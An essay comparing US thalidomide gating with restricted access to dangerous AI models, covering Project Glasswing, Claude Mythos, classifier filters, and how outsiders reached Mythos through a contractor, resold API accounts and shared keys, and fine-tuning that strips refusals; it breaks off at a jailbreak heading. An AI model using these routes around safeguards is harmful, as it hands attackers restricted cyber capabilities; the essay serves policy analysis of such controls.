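# Why pharmacy-style gating may fail for AI: copying, leakage and capabilities that cannot be recalled

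## Thalidomide's restricted return and the comparison with AI

Thalidomide is a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal put on the market in 1957. Doctors in 46 countries gave it to patients for anxiety, poor sleep and morning sickness, although nobody had tested it on pregnant women. More than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities, often shortened or missing limbs, and thousands of other pregnancies ended in miscarriage. In 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia traced the deformities to the drug, and its sellers took it off the market in one country after another.

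The United States was a partial exception. Frances Oldham Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines there, found flaws in the research behind the drug and withheld approval. The drug never went on general sale, but American doctors handed out trial supplies, and some American children suffered the same injuries. The FDA approved thalidomide for the first time in July 1998, so the drug "returned" only in the sense that a medicine most of the world had abandoned came back into use.

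Thalidomide came back because it has effects besides sedation. According to Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacists Advancing Immunomodulatory Care in Multiple Myeloma*, researchers found that it reduces inflammation and hinders the growth of new blood vessels. The FDA's 1998 approval covered erythema nodosum leprosum, a complication of leprosy that causes painful, inflamed lumps in the skin. In May 2006 the FDA added multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, for newly diagnosed patients who take thalidomide with the steroid dexamethasone.

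Thalidomide was still dangerous in pregnancy. A single capsule of any strength can cause severe birth defects, according to the current label for Thalomid, the American brand, reproduced in Guideline Central's *Thalidomide (Thalomid) Drug Information*. A ban would have denied patients a useful treatment, and ordinary prescription would have risked another disaster. The FDA chose gating, which means supplying a product only to approved people, on set conditions.

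The manufacturer, Celgene, ran the 1998 version of the gate, the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (S.T.E.P.S.). Patients received written warnings, could watch a video about them and signed a form confirming that they understood. They also gave their names and addresses to a national registry and answered telephone surveys. Under Celgene's 2006 label, *Thalomid PI*, a doctor could treat a woman who could become pregnant only if the alternatives were inappropriate and she met a list of conditions, including that she could reliably carry out instructions.

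In 2007 the FDA gained the power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that a manufacturer must run to sell a risky drug. S.T.E.P.S. became the Thalomid REMS and kept its basic design.

### One month's supply

The steps are easiest to follow for a patient under the strictest rules, a woman with newly diagnosed myeloma who could become pregnant. She is not typical, since the median age of people with the disease is 69, but the FDA defines women who could become pregnant broadly. The category includes any sexually mature female unless she has had a hysterectomy, has had both ovaries removed or has gone 24 months without a period after a natural menopause.

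Her doctor must first be certified, which means enrolling in the programme and accepting its rules. Doctor and patient then sign a Patient-Physician Agreement Form. In the version the FDA (2013) posted, the patient promised to complete a confidential survey every month, keep the capsules out of the reach of children and return any she did not take, with Celgene paying for the shipping. She also allowed her doctors and pharmacies to share her medical information.

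A woman who could become pregnant must either abstain from heterosexual sex or use two reliable methods of birth control at the same time, starting four weeks before treatment and continuing through treatment, any pauses in it and the four weeks after it ends. She takes two pregnancy tests before the first prescription, one 10 to 14 days ahead and the other within the last 24 hours. She then takes a test weekly for the first month and monthly after that, or every two weeks if her periods are irregular.

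Once the test results are negative, the doctor completes a survey and receives an authorization number, which goes on the prescription. Prescribers do this monthly for patients on thalidomide, lenalidomide or pomalidomide, according to Gaspar and Kawasaki (2025), two cancer pharmacists at Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut. Lenalidomide and pomalidomide are chemical relatives of thalidomide and have very similar programmes. The order form of the specialty pharmacy Accredo has a space for the number and a box for each of six types of patient, sorted by sex, age and ability to become pregnant.

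The prescription can go only to a certified pharmacy, usually one that works by mail order. The pharmacy guide of the Lenalidomide REMS sets out the next exchange in the most detail:

1. The pharmacist accepts the prescription only if it carries an authorization number and the patient's risk category. For a woman who could become pregnant, the number expires seven days after her last pregnancy test.
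2. A certified counsellor goes through the risks with her and completes a checklist.
3. The pharmacist contacts the programme and enters the pharmacy's identifier, the authorization number, and the quantity and strength of the capsules.
4. The programme issues a confirmation number, which is good for 24 hours. Without it the pharmacist may not dispense.

That guide is undated and concerns the sister drug, so the time limits for thalidomide today could differ. The confirmation number requirement certainly applies to thalidomide. When the FDA approved the first generic version in April 2023, it told the applicant to report every prescription that a pharmacy dispensed without one of these numbers.

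The patient receives at most 28 days' worth of capsules, with no refills. To get more, she needs another test, another set of surveys, and a new prescription with a new authorization number. The pharmacy may fill it only when she has seven days' supply or less at home. A year of uninterrupted treatment requires about thirteen prescriptions. A patient who needs a larger supply for travel must arrange it with the programme, the insurer and the pharmacy no more than a week before leaving.

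Men face fewer requirements. They take no tests, but because thalidomide passes into semen, they must use condoms during treatment and for up to four weeks afterwards, even if they have had a vasectomy, and may not donate sperm. No patient may give blood, because it could reach a pregnant woman.

### Who keeps the register and who can refuse

Thalomid's manufacturer, Bristol Myers Squibb, which acquired Celgene in 2019, owns the register, runs the programme and decides which pharmacies may dispense the drug. Gaspar and Kawasaki report that Yale New Haven's specialty pharmacy applied for certification several times without success. When they wrote, no pharmacy in Connecticut was authorised to dispense lenalidomide, so patients there received it by post from other states.

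Several parties can therefore stop a sale. The doctor can decline to prescribe, the pharmacist can decline to dispense, and the company can withhold the number they both need or remove either of them from the programme. An insurer can refuse to pay, though it cannot block the sale. FEP Blue's *Thalomid thalidomide* (2026), the coverage policy of a health plan for US federal employees, makes payment conditional on enrolment in the REMS and two negative pregnancy tests.

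The FDA approves the rules, reads the company's reports and can carry out inspections, but it takes no part in individual sales. In December 2024, its inspections found lapses in the audit schedule for Thalomid and in the monitoring of pregnancy tests, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483* (2024).

The reporting plan that the agency attached to the 2023 generic approval requires the manufacturer to count five kinds of breach each year: prescriptions written by uncertified doctors, prescriptions filled by uncertified pharmacies, prescriptions that went to people outside the register, supplies of more than 28 days, and shipments to the wrong pharmacies. The manufacturer must name the cause of each breach and say what it did in response. It must also investigate every reported pregnancy. The breaches can be counted because the capsules move in known quantities between known parties.

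### The rules of 2021 and the rules of 2026

The fullest comparison of such programmes is *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* (Brown, Kesselheim and Sarpatwari, 2023). It covers every REMS in place on 1 September 2021 that was meant to prevent birth defects, which teratogenic drugs can cause. There were 11, for 10 drugs, among 62 REMS of all kinds. For each, the paper records who had to use contraception, which methods counted and when pregnancy tests were due, then compares these rules with what was known about the drug's danger.

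Thalomid was in the strictest group, along with lenalidomide, the two programmes for pomalidomide and, on most points, the acne drug isotretinoin. These programmes all required contraception for men as well as women, and more than one pregnancy test before treatment. Women could not meet the contraception requirement with two barrier methods, such as a condom and a diaphragm. They could choose abstinence instead of contraception, but still had to take the tests. Only the programmes for thalidomide and its relatives required weekly testing in the first month.

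The strictness of the programmes only loosely matched the danger of the drugs. Thalidomide and isotretinoin were rated high-risk on excellent evidence. Mycophenolate, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, was rated moderate-to-high on fair-to-good human evidence, but its programme consisted of voluntary recommendations. The size of the risk was undetermined for six of the ten drugs. Brown and colleagues point out that the law also requires the FDA to weigh other factors, such as how many people will take a drug and how ill they are, but that these did not explain all the differences either. A gate is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a product is compared with products that have none.

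Most of what they recorded for thalidomide still holds in 2026, with two exceptions. The current label still requires two methods of contraception, from four weeks before treatment until four weeks after it, and the same schedule of pregnancy tests. The insurer's policy that took effect in April 2026 matches the label.

One small change concerns the separate brochure on emergency contraception that doctors had to give women in 2021. On 27 April 2026 the FDA approved revisions to the lenalidomide programme that removed the brochure and moved its contents into the guides for prescribers and patients. The stated purpose was to match the programmes for Thalomid and pomalidomide, which suggests that thalidomide patients had already stopped receiving the brochure.

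The other change, which matters more for the structure, is that a second company may now make thalidomide, but only under similar restrictions. In 2021 the drug had one manufacturer and one programme. In 2023 the FDA approved a single strength of a generic version from Natco Pharma, an Indian company, and on 24 April 2026 it approved the remaining three. The generic has its own programme, the Thalidomide REMS, which is separate from Bristol Myers Squibb's but comparable to it. Natco must have the programme fully working before it ships anything, and the FDA requires that later generic makers be able to join.

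### The same arrangement for an AI model

AI developers have begun to place similar restrictions on models whose abilities they consider dangerous, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. Anthropic, for example, has limited Claude Mythos to selected users.

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called **weights**. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve the model's output, and everything the model can do depends on them. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, running it takes far less, and copying the file takes less still. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model without the developer's agreement.

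Developers release models in two main ways. A **hosted model** stays on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users send it requests over the internet without ever holding the weights. With an **open-weight model**, the developer publishes the weights, which anyone can download, run privately and alter.

A **safeguard** is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a filter that scans each request and answer. These filters work on a hosted model because every request passes through the developer's system, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block.

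**Fine-tuning** changes a finished model's behaviour by training it further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes so that it writes better ones. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove trained refusals, and it needs only a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model. **Distillation** trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. This requires a large number of answers from the stronger model, but not access to its weights.

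A programme that gives vetted users a model, or uses of it, that the public is refused goes by the name of **trusted access**. It lines up with the thalidomide programme roughly like this:

| Thalidomide in the US | A restricted hosted model |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, which makes the drug and runs the register | Developer, which trains the model and runs the accounts |
| Certified doctor, who judges whether the patient should have it | Usually the developer's own vetting of applicants |
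| Enrolled patient | Vetted user |
| Certified pharmacy | Servers of the developer or its cloud partner |
| One dispensing, of 28 days' capsules at most | One request and its answer |
| Confirmation number before each dispensing | Automatic check of the account and the request |
| Removal from the register | Closure of the account |

The comparison with thalidomide holds fairly well for a hosted model, and in one respect the developer has more control. Bristol Myers Squibb has to trust patients with the capsules it supplies every month, whereas a developer supplies only answers. The developer can check every request as it arrives and cut off a user between requests. But it has far more to check, because a patient collects thalidomide about thirteen times a year, while a busy user of an AI model may send thousands of requests in a week, too many for anyone to review by hand. AI access also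 largely lacks independent professionals. Thalidomide reaches the patient through a doctor and a pharmacist, who could each lose their licence, but an AI developer often does the vetting, checking and supplying itself.

The comparison with thalidomide fails once a model's weights leave the developer's control, whether by publication or theft. A capsule is used up when the patient swallows it, and having one doesn't enable her to make more, whereas a copy of the weights can answer any number of requests and be copied any number of times. Distillation weakens the comparison even for hosted models, because others can collect a model's individual answers and use them to train a rival.

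Whether developers should restrict a given capability depends on how much harm it could do and how much good the refused users would have done with it, and reasonable people differ on both. The case of mycophenolate suggests that even regulators with decades of practice do not settle such questions consistently. If a capability should be restricted, whether the restriction can be enforced is a separate question.

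The restriction on thalidomide holds if nobody takes the drug outside the programme and no patient takes it while pregnant. A restriction on an AI capability holds if people the developer has turned away cannot get the same capability another way, such as through a borrowed account, a jailbreak, a stolen file or a different model. Even a temporary restriction can be useful. The period between a capability's restricted release and its wide availability is its **lead time**, which defenders can use, for instance, to repair software before attackers get a model that finds the flaws. The value of a temporary restriction depends on how long the lead time lasts and what people do with it.

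## How well drug gating has worked and what it depends on

Between September 1998 and the end of 2004, about 124,000 Americans registered to take thalidomide under S.T.E.P.S., and the programme recorded one pregnancy in a woman who was on the drug. These figures come from *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006), a review of the programme's records. About 6,000 patients (5%) were women who could become pregnant. Of those women, 72 had a positive pregnancy test, but 69 of the results were false, and two of the women were already pregnant before they received any thalidomide. The remaining woman started treatment after a negative test, stopped when a later test was positive, and had a miscarriage.

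One pregnancy among 6,000 women is a rate of 0.17 per 1,000, or 0.5 per 1,000 if the two earlier pregnancies also count as failures. With so few cases the true rate is uncertain, and the usual 95% confidence interval for a single case extends up to about 0.9 per 1,000.

It is harder to say how many pregnancies the programme prevented, because the review had no comparison group. Figures for isotretinoin, the acne drug, allow a rough estimate. NIH's *Thalidomide* (1997), the summary of a workshop that American health agencies held the year before thalidomide's approval, describes a survey in which women taking isotretinoin had 7.7 pregnancies per 1,000 women per year. That was 7% of the expected rate for women of childbearing age, which puts the expected rate at about 110. If the 6,000 thalidomide patients had each taken the drug for six months and conceived at that rate, about 330 would have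 become pregnant. Most of them had cancer, and seriously ill women conceive less often, but even a tenth of that rate would have meant 33 pregnancies. An ordinary warning from a doctor would have prevented some of those pregnancies too, so the programme probably accounts for only part of the reduction.

The register also omits women who take somebody else's capsules or buy the drug abroad, and it can miss pregnancies that end before the next test or come to light after the patient has left the programme. Celgene both ran the programme and sold the drug. Thalidomide injuries are so distinctive that an affected baby would probably have come to attention anyway, so any missed cases are more likely to have been miscarriages and abortions than births.

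Each of the 69 false positives could delay a cancer patient's treatment until a second test ruled out pregnancy. Pregnancy was so rare among these women, and they took so many tests, that most positive results were false even though the test was accurate.

### Isotretinoin and its younger users

Brown and colleagues found that isotretinoin's programme is almost as strict as thalidomide's, but its record is much worse. The American programme, iPLEDGE, began in 2006 and enrols every patient, prescriber, pharmacy and distributor. In 2019, Tkachenko and colleagues published an analysis of pregnancies reported to the FDA, and *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (2025) puts the number reported between 2006 and 2017 at more than 4,600. The same paper finds no significant improvement on SMART, the less strict programme that iPLEDGE replaced.

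Canada's programme for isotretinoin is voluntary. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarises a Canadian study of 59,271 female patients, which found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment, depending on how the researchers defined a pregnancy.

Germany has had a programme under European rules since 2003. Reinold, Kollhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*, measured its results without a register. They searched the insurance claims of about a fifth of the German population for women whose supply of isotretinoin overlapped the start of a pregnancy, or who collected more in its first eight weeks. This method can find pregnancies that patients would never have reported to a drug company. At least 45% of the pregnancies it found ended in an induced abortion. But claims record what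 a woman collected, not what she took, so the number of pregnancies counted ranged from 172 to 375, depending on assumptions about her daily dose and how long the drug stays in the body.

| Drug and programme | Women | Pregnancies during treatment | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, US, 1998–2004 | about 6,000 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Isotretinoin, US, voluntary survey from 1989 | 210,009 | 623 | 3.0 |
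| Isotretinoin, US, iPLEDGE, 2006–2017 | – | more than 4,600 | 6.5 in the first year, then 3 to 5 a year |
| Isotretinoin, Canada, voluntary programme | 59,271 | 186 to 367 | 3.1 to 6.2 |
| Isotretinoin, Germany, 2004–2019 | 50,936 | 178 (main estimate) | 3.5 |

The studies counted pregnancies in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the gap between the two drugs is too large for the counting methods to explain. If the thalidomide patients had become pregnant at the later iPLEDGE rate, there would have been 18 to 30 cases instead of one.

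For isotretinoin, the compulsory American programme did no better than the voluntary Canadian one. European regulators made their rules stricter in 2018, also with little effect. *Impact of the 2018 revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme* examined prescribing in Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain and found that, after the change, women still became pregnant while taking the drug and doctors still prescribed it to pregnant women.

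A more likely explanation for the gap is who takes each drug. In Germany more than half of the girls and women who used isotretinoin were between 16 and 30. Thalidomide mainly treats a cancer of old age, and Brown and colleagues point out that few women who could become pregnant have that disease. Thalidomide's reputation may also help. At the 1997 workshop an FDA official presented a survey in which most people over 45 vividly remembered pictures of injured infants, while most younger people could not say what thalidomide was. The extra tests in the first month of thalidomide treatment may help too, but we cannot tell from the figures how much of the gap is due to the tests and how much to who takes the drug.

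### Thalidomide in Brazil

Brazil has supplied thalidomide to leprosy patients since 1965. Leprosy is much more common there than in the United States and affects people of all ages, so many more of the patients are young women. One public laboratory makes the tablets, and the health ministry buys them and distributes them free. De Jesus, Santana and Leite (2020), in *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, count almost 104 million tablets bought between 1998 and 2018.

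Brazil's 2011 rules for thalidomide are much like the American ones. A patient needs a special prescription and a signed form, a woman who could become pregnant must show that she uses contraception and takes pregnancy tests, and no patient may receive more than 30 days' supply. The rules also require a national register of patients, but by 2020 the ministry had not built one. Officials who mapped the clinics that dispensed thalidomide between 2014 and 2016 found that some were not accredited to do so. A 2015 survey of primary care centres found a responsible pharmacist in only 43% of them and no computer in 53%. The authorities learned of five more women who had taken thalidomide while pregnant between 2015 and 2018.

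Individual cases show how people have taken the drug despite the rules. In 2005 a woman in Rondônia took her husband's leprosy medicine without knowing she was pregnant. In 2006 a 17-year-old in the state of Rio Grande do Sul, who did not want her pregnancy, took tablets that a doctor had prescribed to her mother for multiple myeloma. She gave birth to twins with malformations, one of whom died. In a 2010 case from Maranhão, a patient's treatment had stopped because she was not using contraception, but she still had tablets at home and took several before she knew she was pregnant. An American-style register would not have listed the first two as patients, and it would have listed the third as no longer receiving the drug.

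To look for injuries across the population, Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues (2011), in *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, counted newborns with limb defects of the kinds thalidomide causes. The hospitals they monitored recorded 152 such babies among 793,177 births between 1982 and 1999, or 1.92 per 10,000. Between 2000 and 2008, when doctors could prescribe the drug for more diseases, the hospitals recorded 109 among 352,037 births, or 3.10 per 10,000.

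The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because several inherited syndromes cause the same defects. When the researchers examined one year's newborns closely, 16 met their definition. Seven of these did not match thalidomide injuries, and another seven had records too incomplete to judge. The other two were likely cases, but both mothers denied taking the drug. Doctors had also become better at spotting defects before birth and may have sent more of these pregnancies to large referral hospitals, many of which were in the study. Without those hospitals, the rate goes from 1.59 to 2.18 per 10,000, but the margins of error overlap, and Vianna and colleagues no longer count it as a rise. On the other hand, the study had little coverage of the rural areas where leprosy is most common and many women give birth at home. The study does not settle whether thalidomide injuries became more frequent,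 and the documented cases are better evidence that the drug leaks through Brazil's controls.

### Supplies from outside the programme

The United States had its own illegal trade in thalidomide before 1998. AIDS patients wanted the drug for mouth ulcers and severe weight loss, and some got it through buyers' clubs, groups that obtained unapproved medicines for their members. One patient's mother told the 1997 workshop that smugglers had brought her son's first supply from Brazil. He later got the drug legally through an FDA program for individual patients.

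The FDA took legal action against the buyers' clubs, but its officials knew that a strict gate could make the problem worse. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation centre, warned that severe restrictions might lead to wider uncontrolled use. James Allen of the American Medical Association, speaking for himself, expected doctors to get around a system with too much paperwork. Even the Thalidomide Victims' Association of Canada feared smuggling and buyers' clubs more than regulated sale. S.T.E.P.S. was a compromise, strict enough to prevent most pregnancies but easy enough that patients would use it.

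The internet has since made it much easier to buy drugs outside such programmes. For *Assessing the availability of the teratogenic drug isotretinoin*, Lagan, Dolk and colleagues (2014) searched for online pharmacies that offered the drug to customers in Britain. Of the 50 they examined, 42 would sell it without a valid prescription. The researchers placed eight orders. A credit card company blocked one payment because the seller was on its fraud list, and the other seven orders arrived by post from India. Laboratory tests showed that all seven contained genuine isotretinoin. None came with a patient leaflet, and three carried no warning about pregnancy. The capsules cost about twice the local price, which is not much of a deterrent. Two of the seven sites were still advertising isotretinoin in mid-2013, 18 months after the British regulator learned of them.

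Counterfeits make illegal buying riskier. *Responding to the Pandemic of Falsified Medicines* cites a survey of more than 10,000 online pharmacies, 96% of which operated illegally. In Indonesia, *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines* asked manufacturers to check 578 samples against their production records. Twenty-one were fakes, and 15 of those came from unregulated internet sellers. But only seven of the 21 failed laboratory tests. Many had false expiry dates, which suggests some were old stock with new labels. People who buy outside regulated channels therefore take a real risk, but often get a drug that works.

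### Six conditions for a drug gate

These records suggest six conditions that a gate depends on. American thalidomide comes close to meeting them all, though each has exceptions.

1. **Each dose must be made, and is used up.** Nobody can copy a capsule, so a leak stays small unless someone keeps feeding it. Even a small leak of thalidomide can do severe harm.

2. **Supply passes through few licensed hands.** In the United States the manufacturer's control extends to the pharmacies. Brazil has a single producer, but officials counted 2,843 clinics dispensing the drug in 2016, and until 2010 nobody knew exactly where the tablets went. Control at the factory is little use if nobody watches the counter.

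3. **Most users want the protection.** A thalidomide patient has every reason to avoid having an injured child, and the programme mostly helps her to do what she already intends. Isotretinoin patients presumably feel the same, yet several in every thousand become pregnant. People can share a programme's aim and still forget a pill or skip a precaution.

4. **Few others can make the product.** The recipe for thalidomide is no secret, and manufacturers in Brazil and India produce it. What limits supply is the need for a factory, ingredients and a way to reach customers. The packages of isotretinoin from India show what happens when producers abroad can reach customers directly.

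5. **The buyer cannot remove its controls.** Most of a drug's controls lie in the supply chain, out of the patient's reach. The controls on capsules she already has are much weaker, amounting to a warning on the packet and her own promise not to share them.

6. **Supply can be stopped, and stock runs out.** A pharmacy can refuse the next prescription, and a manufacturer can recall a drug from the shelves. Even if patients ignore the recall, they soon finish what they have, which in the American programme is at most 28 days' worth. As the woman in Maranhão found, a few weeks of leftover tablets can be enough to cause harm.

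A gate can still work when one condition is weak, if the others hold. Isotretinoin has forgetful users and foreign suppliers, but its gate still seems to prevent most of the pregnancies that would otherwise occur. A gate is weakened most when others can supply the product and users are determined to get it.

### Cooperative and hostile users

That combination underlies a serious objection to comparing AI with thalidomide. Thalidomide patients share the programme's aim of treatment without injury to a child. Someone who seeks an AI model's help with a cyberattack wants the harm that the gate exists to prevent, and will lie on a form, borrow an account or look for another supplier. On this view, controlled opioids are a better comparison, because many of the people who seek them illegally want the effect that the rules are meant to deny them.

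Gating can fail when demand is strong, as it has with opioids. American law requires doctors to register before they prescribe the strongest medical opioids, and the government limits how much manufacturers may produce each year. People still obtained them through forged prescriptions, dishonest clinics and relatives' medicine cabinets. Some manufacturers made tablets that were harder to crush and inject, but users could switch to heroin. Illegally made fentanyl, which is produced without opium poppies and sold outside pharmacies, has caused most American opioid deaths in recent years.

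Misoprostol in Brazil is a similar example. Doctors first prescribed it for stomach ulcers, but it also makes the womb contract, and women used it to end pregnancies in a country where abortion is largely illegal. Brazil took it off the market for that reason. Mazzu-Nascimento, Melo and colleagues (2017) report in *Teratogens* that about 5% of Brazilian women still use it illegally to end unwanted pregnancies. When it fails, it can injure the fetus. In one study, fetuses exposed to it had 2.74 times the usual risk of birth defects. These women intend nobody any harm, but like opioid buyers they want a drug they can't get legally, and a ban stricter than any REMS did not stop them.

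The objection is right about the S.T.E.P.S. figures. One pregnancy among 6,000 women measures only how well the programme guides people who have agreed to its rules. The register never counted people who had not agreed, so the figure is not evidence that a similar gate would keep out an attacker.

The objection goes too far if it treats every AI user as hostile. A hospital's security team that applies for a restricted model wants to make its software safer and has good reason to protect its account. Thalidomide is the closer comparison for such users, because the main risks are errors and carelessness, which training, identity checks and monitoring can reduce. Thalidomide's history also includes people who broke the rules without wanting the harm those rules were meant to prevent, such as the members of the buyers' clubs. Some of them switched to a legal route once there was one, and AI developers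 may likewise reduce evasion by giving legitimate users a practical way to apply.

Opioids are an imperfect comparison too. Dependence keeps bringing the same buyers back, and their money supports a large criminal industry. Far fewer people want to build a weapon or attack a hospital, so the illegal market for a dangerous AI capability might be much smaller. But the harm from opioids is spread over many users, so a gate that stops half the diversion may prevent about half the damage. A single successful misuse of the most dangerous AI capabilities could be a disaster, so stopping half the attempts would not be nearly enough.

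A gate against hostile users has to work without their cooperation. It can still work if they cannot make the product, take it from someone who has it or buy it from another supplier. Misoprostol and fentanyl had other suppliers, and the legal gates could not stop determined buyers from getting them.

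## Restricted access to hosted models: impostors, resold accounts and jailbreaks

When a hosted model is new, its developer is the only supplier because nobody outside the company has the weights. Until a rival trains something as capable, a determined buyer must get past the developer's controls or go without. Of all the ways AI is distributed, this is the one where gating is most likely to keep out hostile users.

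Before a hosted model answers, its developer can check who is asking and use safeguards to limit what the model will do for them. The identity check usually ties each account to a person or organisation that the developer has vetted. The safeguards can then vary by user, so the same model can search software for flaws for a hospital's security team and refuse to do so for a stranger. Pharmacy has no close equivalent to these safeguards, because a capsule acts the same way on everyone who swallows it.

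Impostors and borrowed accounts defeat the identity check, while jailbreaks defeat the safeguards.

### Who may use the restricted models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would withhold a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview could also write code to exploit the flaws it found. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that in testing it reproduced a flaw and demonstrated an attack on it at the first attempt 83.1% of the time.

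Anthropic supplied the model to defenders through Project Glasswing. It initially chose eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. They accessed the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

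Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release similarly capable models in six to 18 months. Anthropic expected to have that much lead time and meant to use it for repairs through Glasswing.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, takes applications from companies and from individuals, who must show government identification. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a passkey held on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Such a passkey is harder for a thief to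 copy than a password. Members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but lose the restricted abilities. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access, and its tiers include Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. On 6 October 2026 it launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers that security teams can apply for, and it is moving the Glasswing members into the tier named Specialized Access. An application process is fairer to small hospitals and freelance researchers who would not have been invited, but it also lets impostors apply.

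A passport shows who somebody is, but not what they intend to do. The thalidomide programme can test for pregnancy, but a developer can't test whether an applicant intends to attack a hospital, and can only look at indirect evidence such as their employer and published work. A criminal with a clean record and a job in computer security might well pass. Vetting still helps, because an applicant who has handed over a passport has more to lose and is easier to find afterwards.

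### The public Fable and the restricted Mythos

On 9 June 2026, about two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic put the same level of ability on general sale by releasing Claude Fable 5 with strict filters. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, to the Glasswing members. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two products as one underlying model with different safeguards.

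The filters are separate, smaller AI systems that Anthropic calls classifiers. They scan the conversation for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs that somebody is collecting answers to train a rival model. When a classifier triggers, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead of Fable, and the user is notified. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests. A student whose innocent question about enzymes triggers a classifier still gets an answer from the weaker model rather than a refusal.

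Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version that removes the biology and chemistry filters but keeps the cybersecurity filters. Permission therefore depends on the subject as well as the person. Someone who stole an account from a virologist or a bank's security team would avoid only the filters removed for that user's field.

Identity checks protect Mythos 5, whose users face fewer filters. Almost anybody can open an account to use Fable 5, so identity checks give it little protection and its safety depends heavily on filters.

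### Outsiders reach Mythos on the first day

The identity check on Mythos Preview reportedly failed on the day Anthropic announced the model. *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access that day and had used the model regularly since. The report relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents Bloomberg had seen.

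*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group a way in. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that supplies training services to AI developers. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks.

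Anthropic's spokesperson said only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, without confirming that the group got in or explaining how. Bloomberg reported that the group was still using the model two weeks after the announcement, and neither article gives a date on which Anthropic shut them out.

If the account is right, the group got in through a supplier without fooling the people who vetted Glasswing's members, much as a thief might take thalidomide from a warehouse without meeting a pharmacist. David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that something like it was bound to happen. Glasswing had a few dozen members, but he thought that thousands of people inside those companies probably had access. He also claimed that China must already have breached the model, but that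 is a guess. The success of one group with a contractor among its members is little evidence of what a foreign intelligence service has done.

Neither article suggests that the group took the weights. They sent requests to a model on somebody else's computers, so Anthropic could end their access once it found how they were getting in. But their access could have lasted until someone noticed it, and a security team has little reason to notice people who ask harmless questions.

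### Shared and resold accounts

Most unauthorised use doesn't require guessing where a model is. People log in to an account with a password, and programs use a key, which is a long string of characters. Anyone who has the key can usually use the account. Colleagues share keys to save time, programmers leave them in code they publish, and thieves look for them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers who use AI can now find a forgotten key in minutes, where it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

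Resellers obtain accounts, by theft or by signing up under false pretences, and pass customers' requests through them for a fee. The developer sees only the reseller's account, so even if it carefully checked the account's owner, it may know nothing about the people sending the requests.

The NCSC mentioned this trade in November 2026, when it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of such attacks to largely autonomous hacking tools, combined with either cheap open-weight models or "illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which programs send requests to a model.) Attackers had used tools that security teams built to test their own defences against other people's systems.

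This is good evidence that attackers use resold access, but weak evidence about the most restricted models. The NCSC did not say which models the resellers offered or how many attacks involved them, and it judged that attackers could typically already get the abilities the tools gave them. Resellers may well sell mostly ordinary accounts, which are easier to get than a place in Glasswing and good enough for most criminals.

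OpenAI's passkey rule should stop some of this, because a thief who has a member's password still lacks the device. But it doesn't stop a member who logs in properly and then relays requests for a friend or a paying customer. Such a relay can serve hundreds of customers until the developer notices, whereas a thalidomide patient has only a month's capsules to share.

The developer has ways to spot a resold account. An account that belongs to one researcher but sends requests day and night, in several languages and on unrelated projects, probably has more than one user. A careful reseller can make each account look normal by spreading customers over many of them, but this costs more and requires more identities.

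### How long a jailbreak takes

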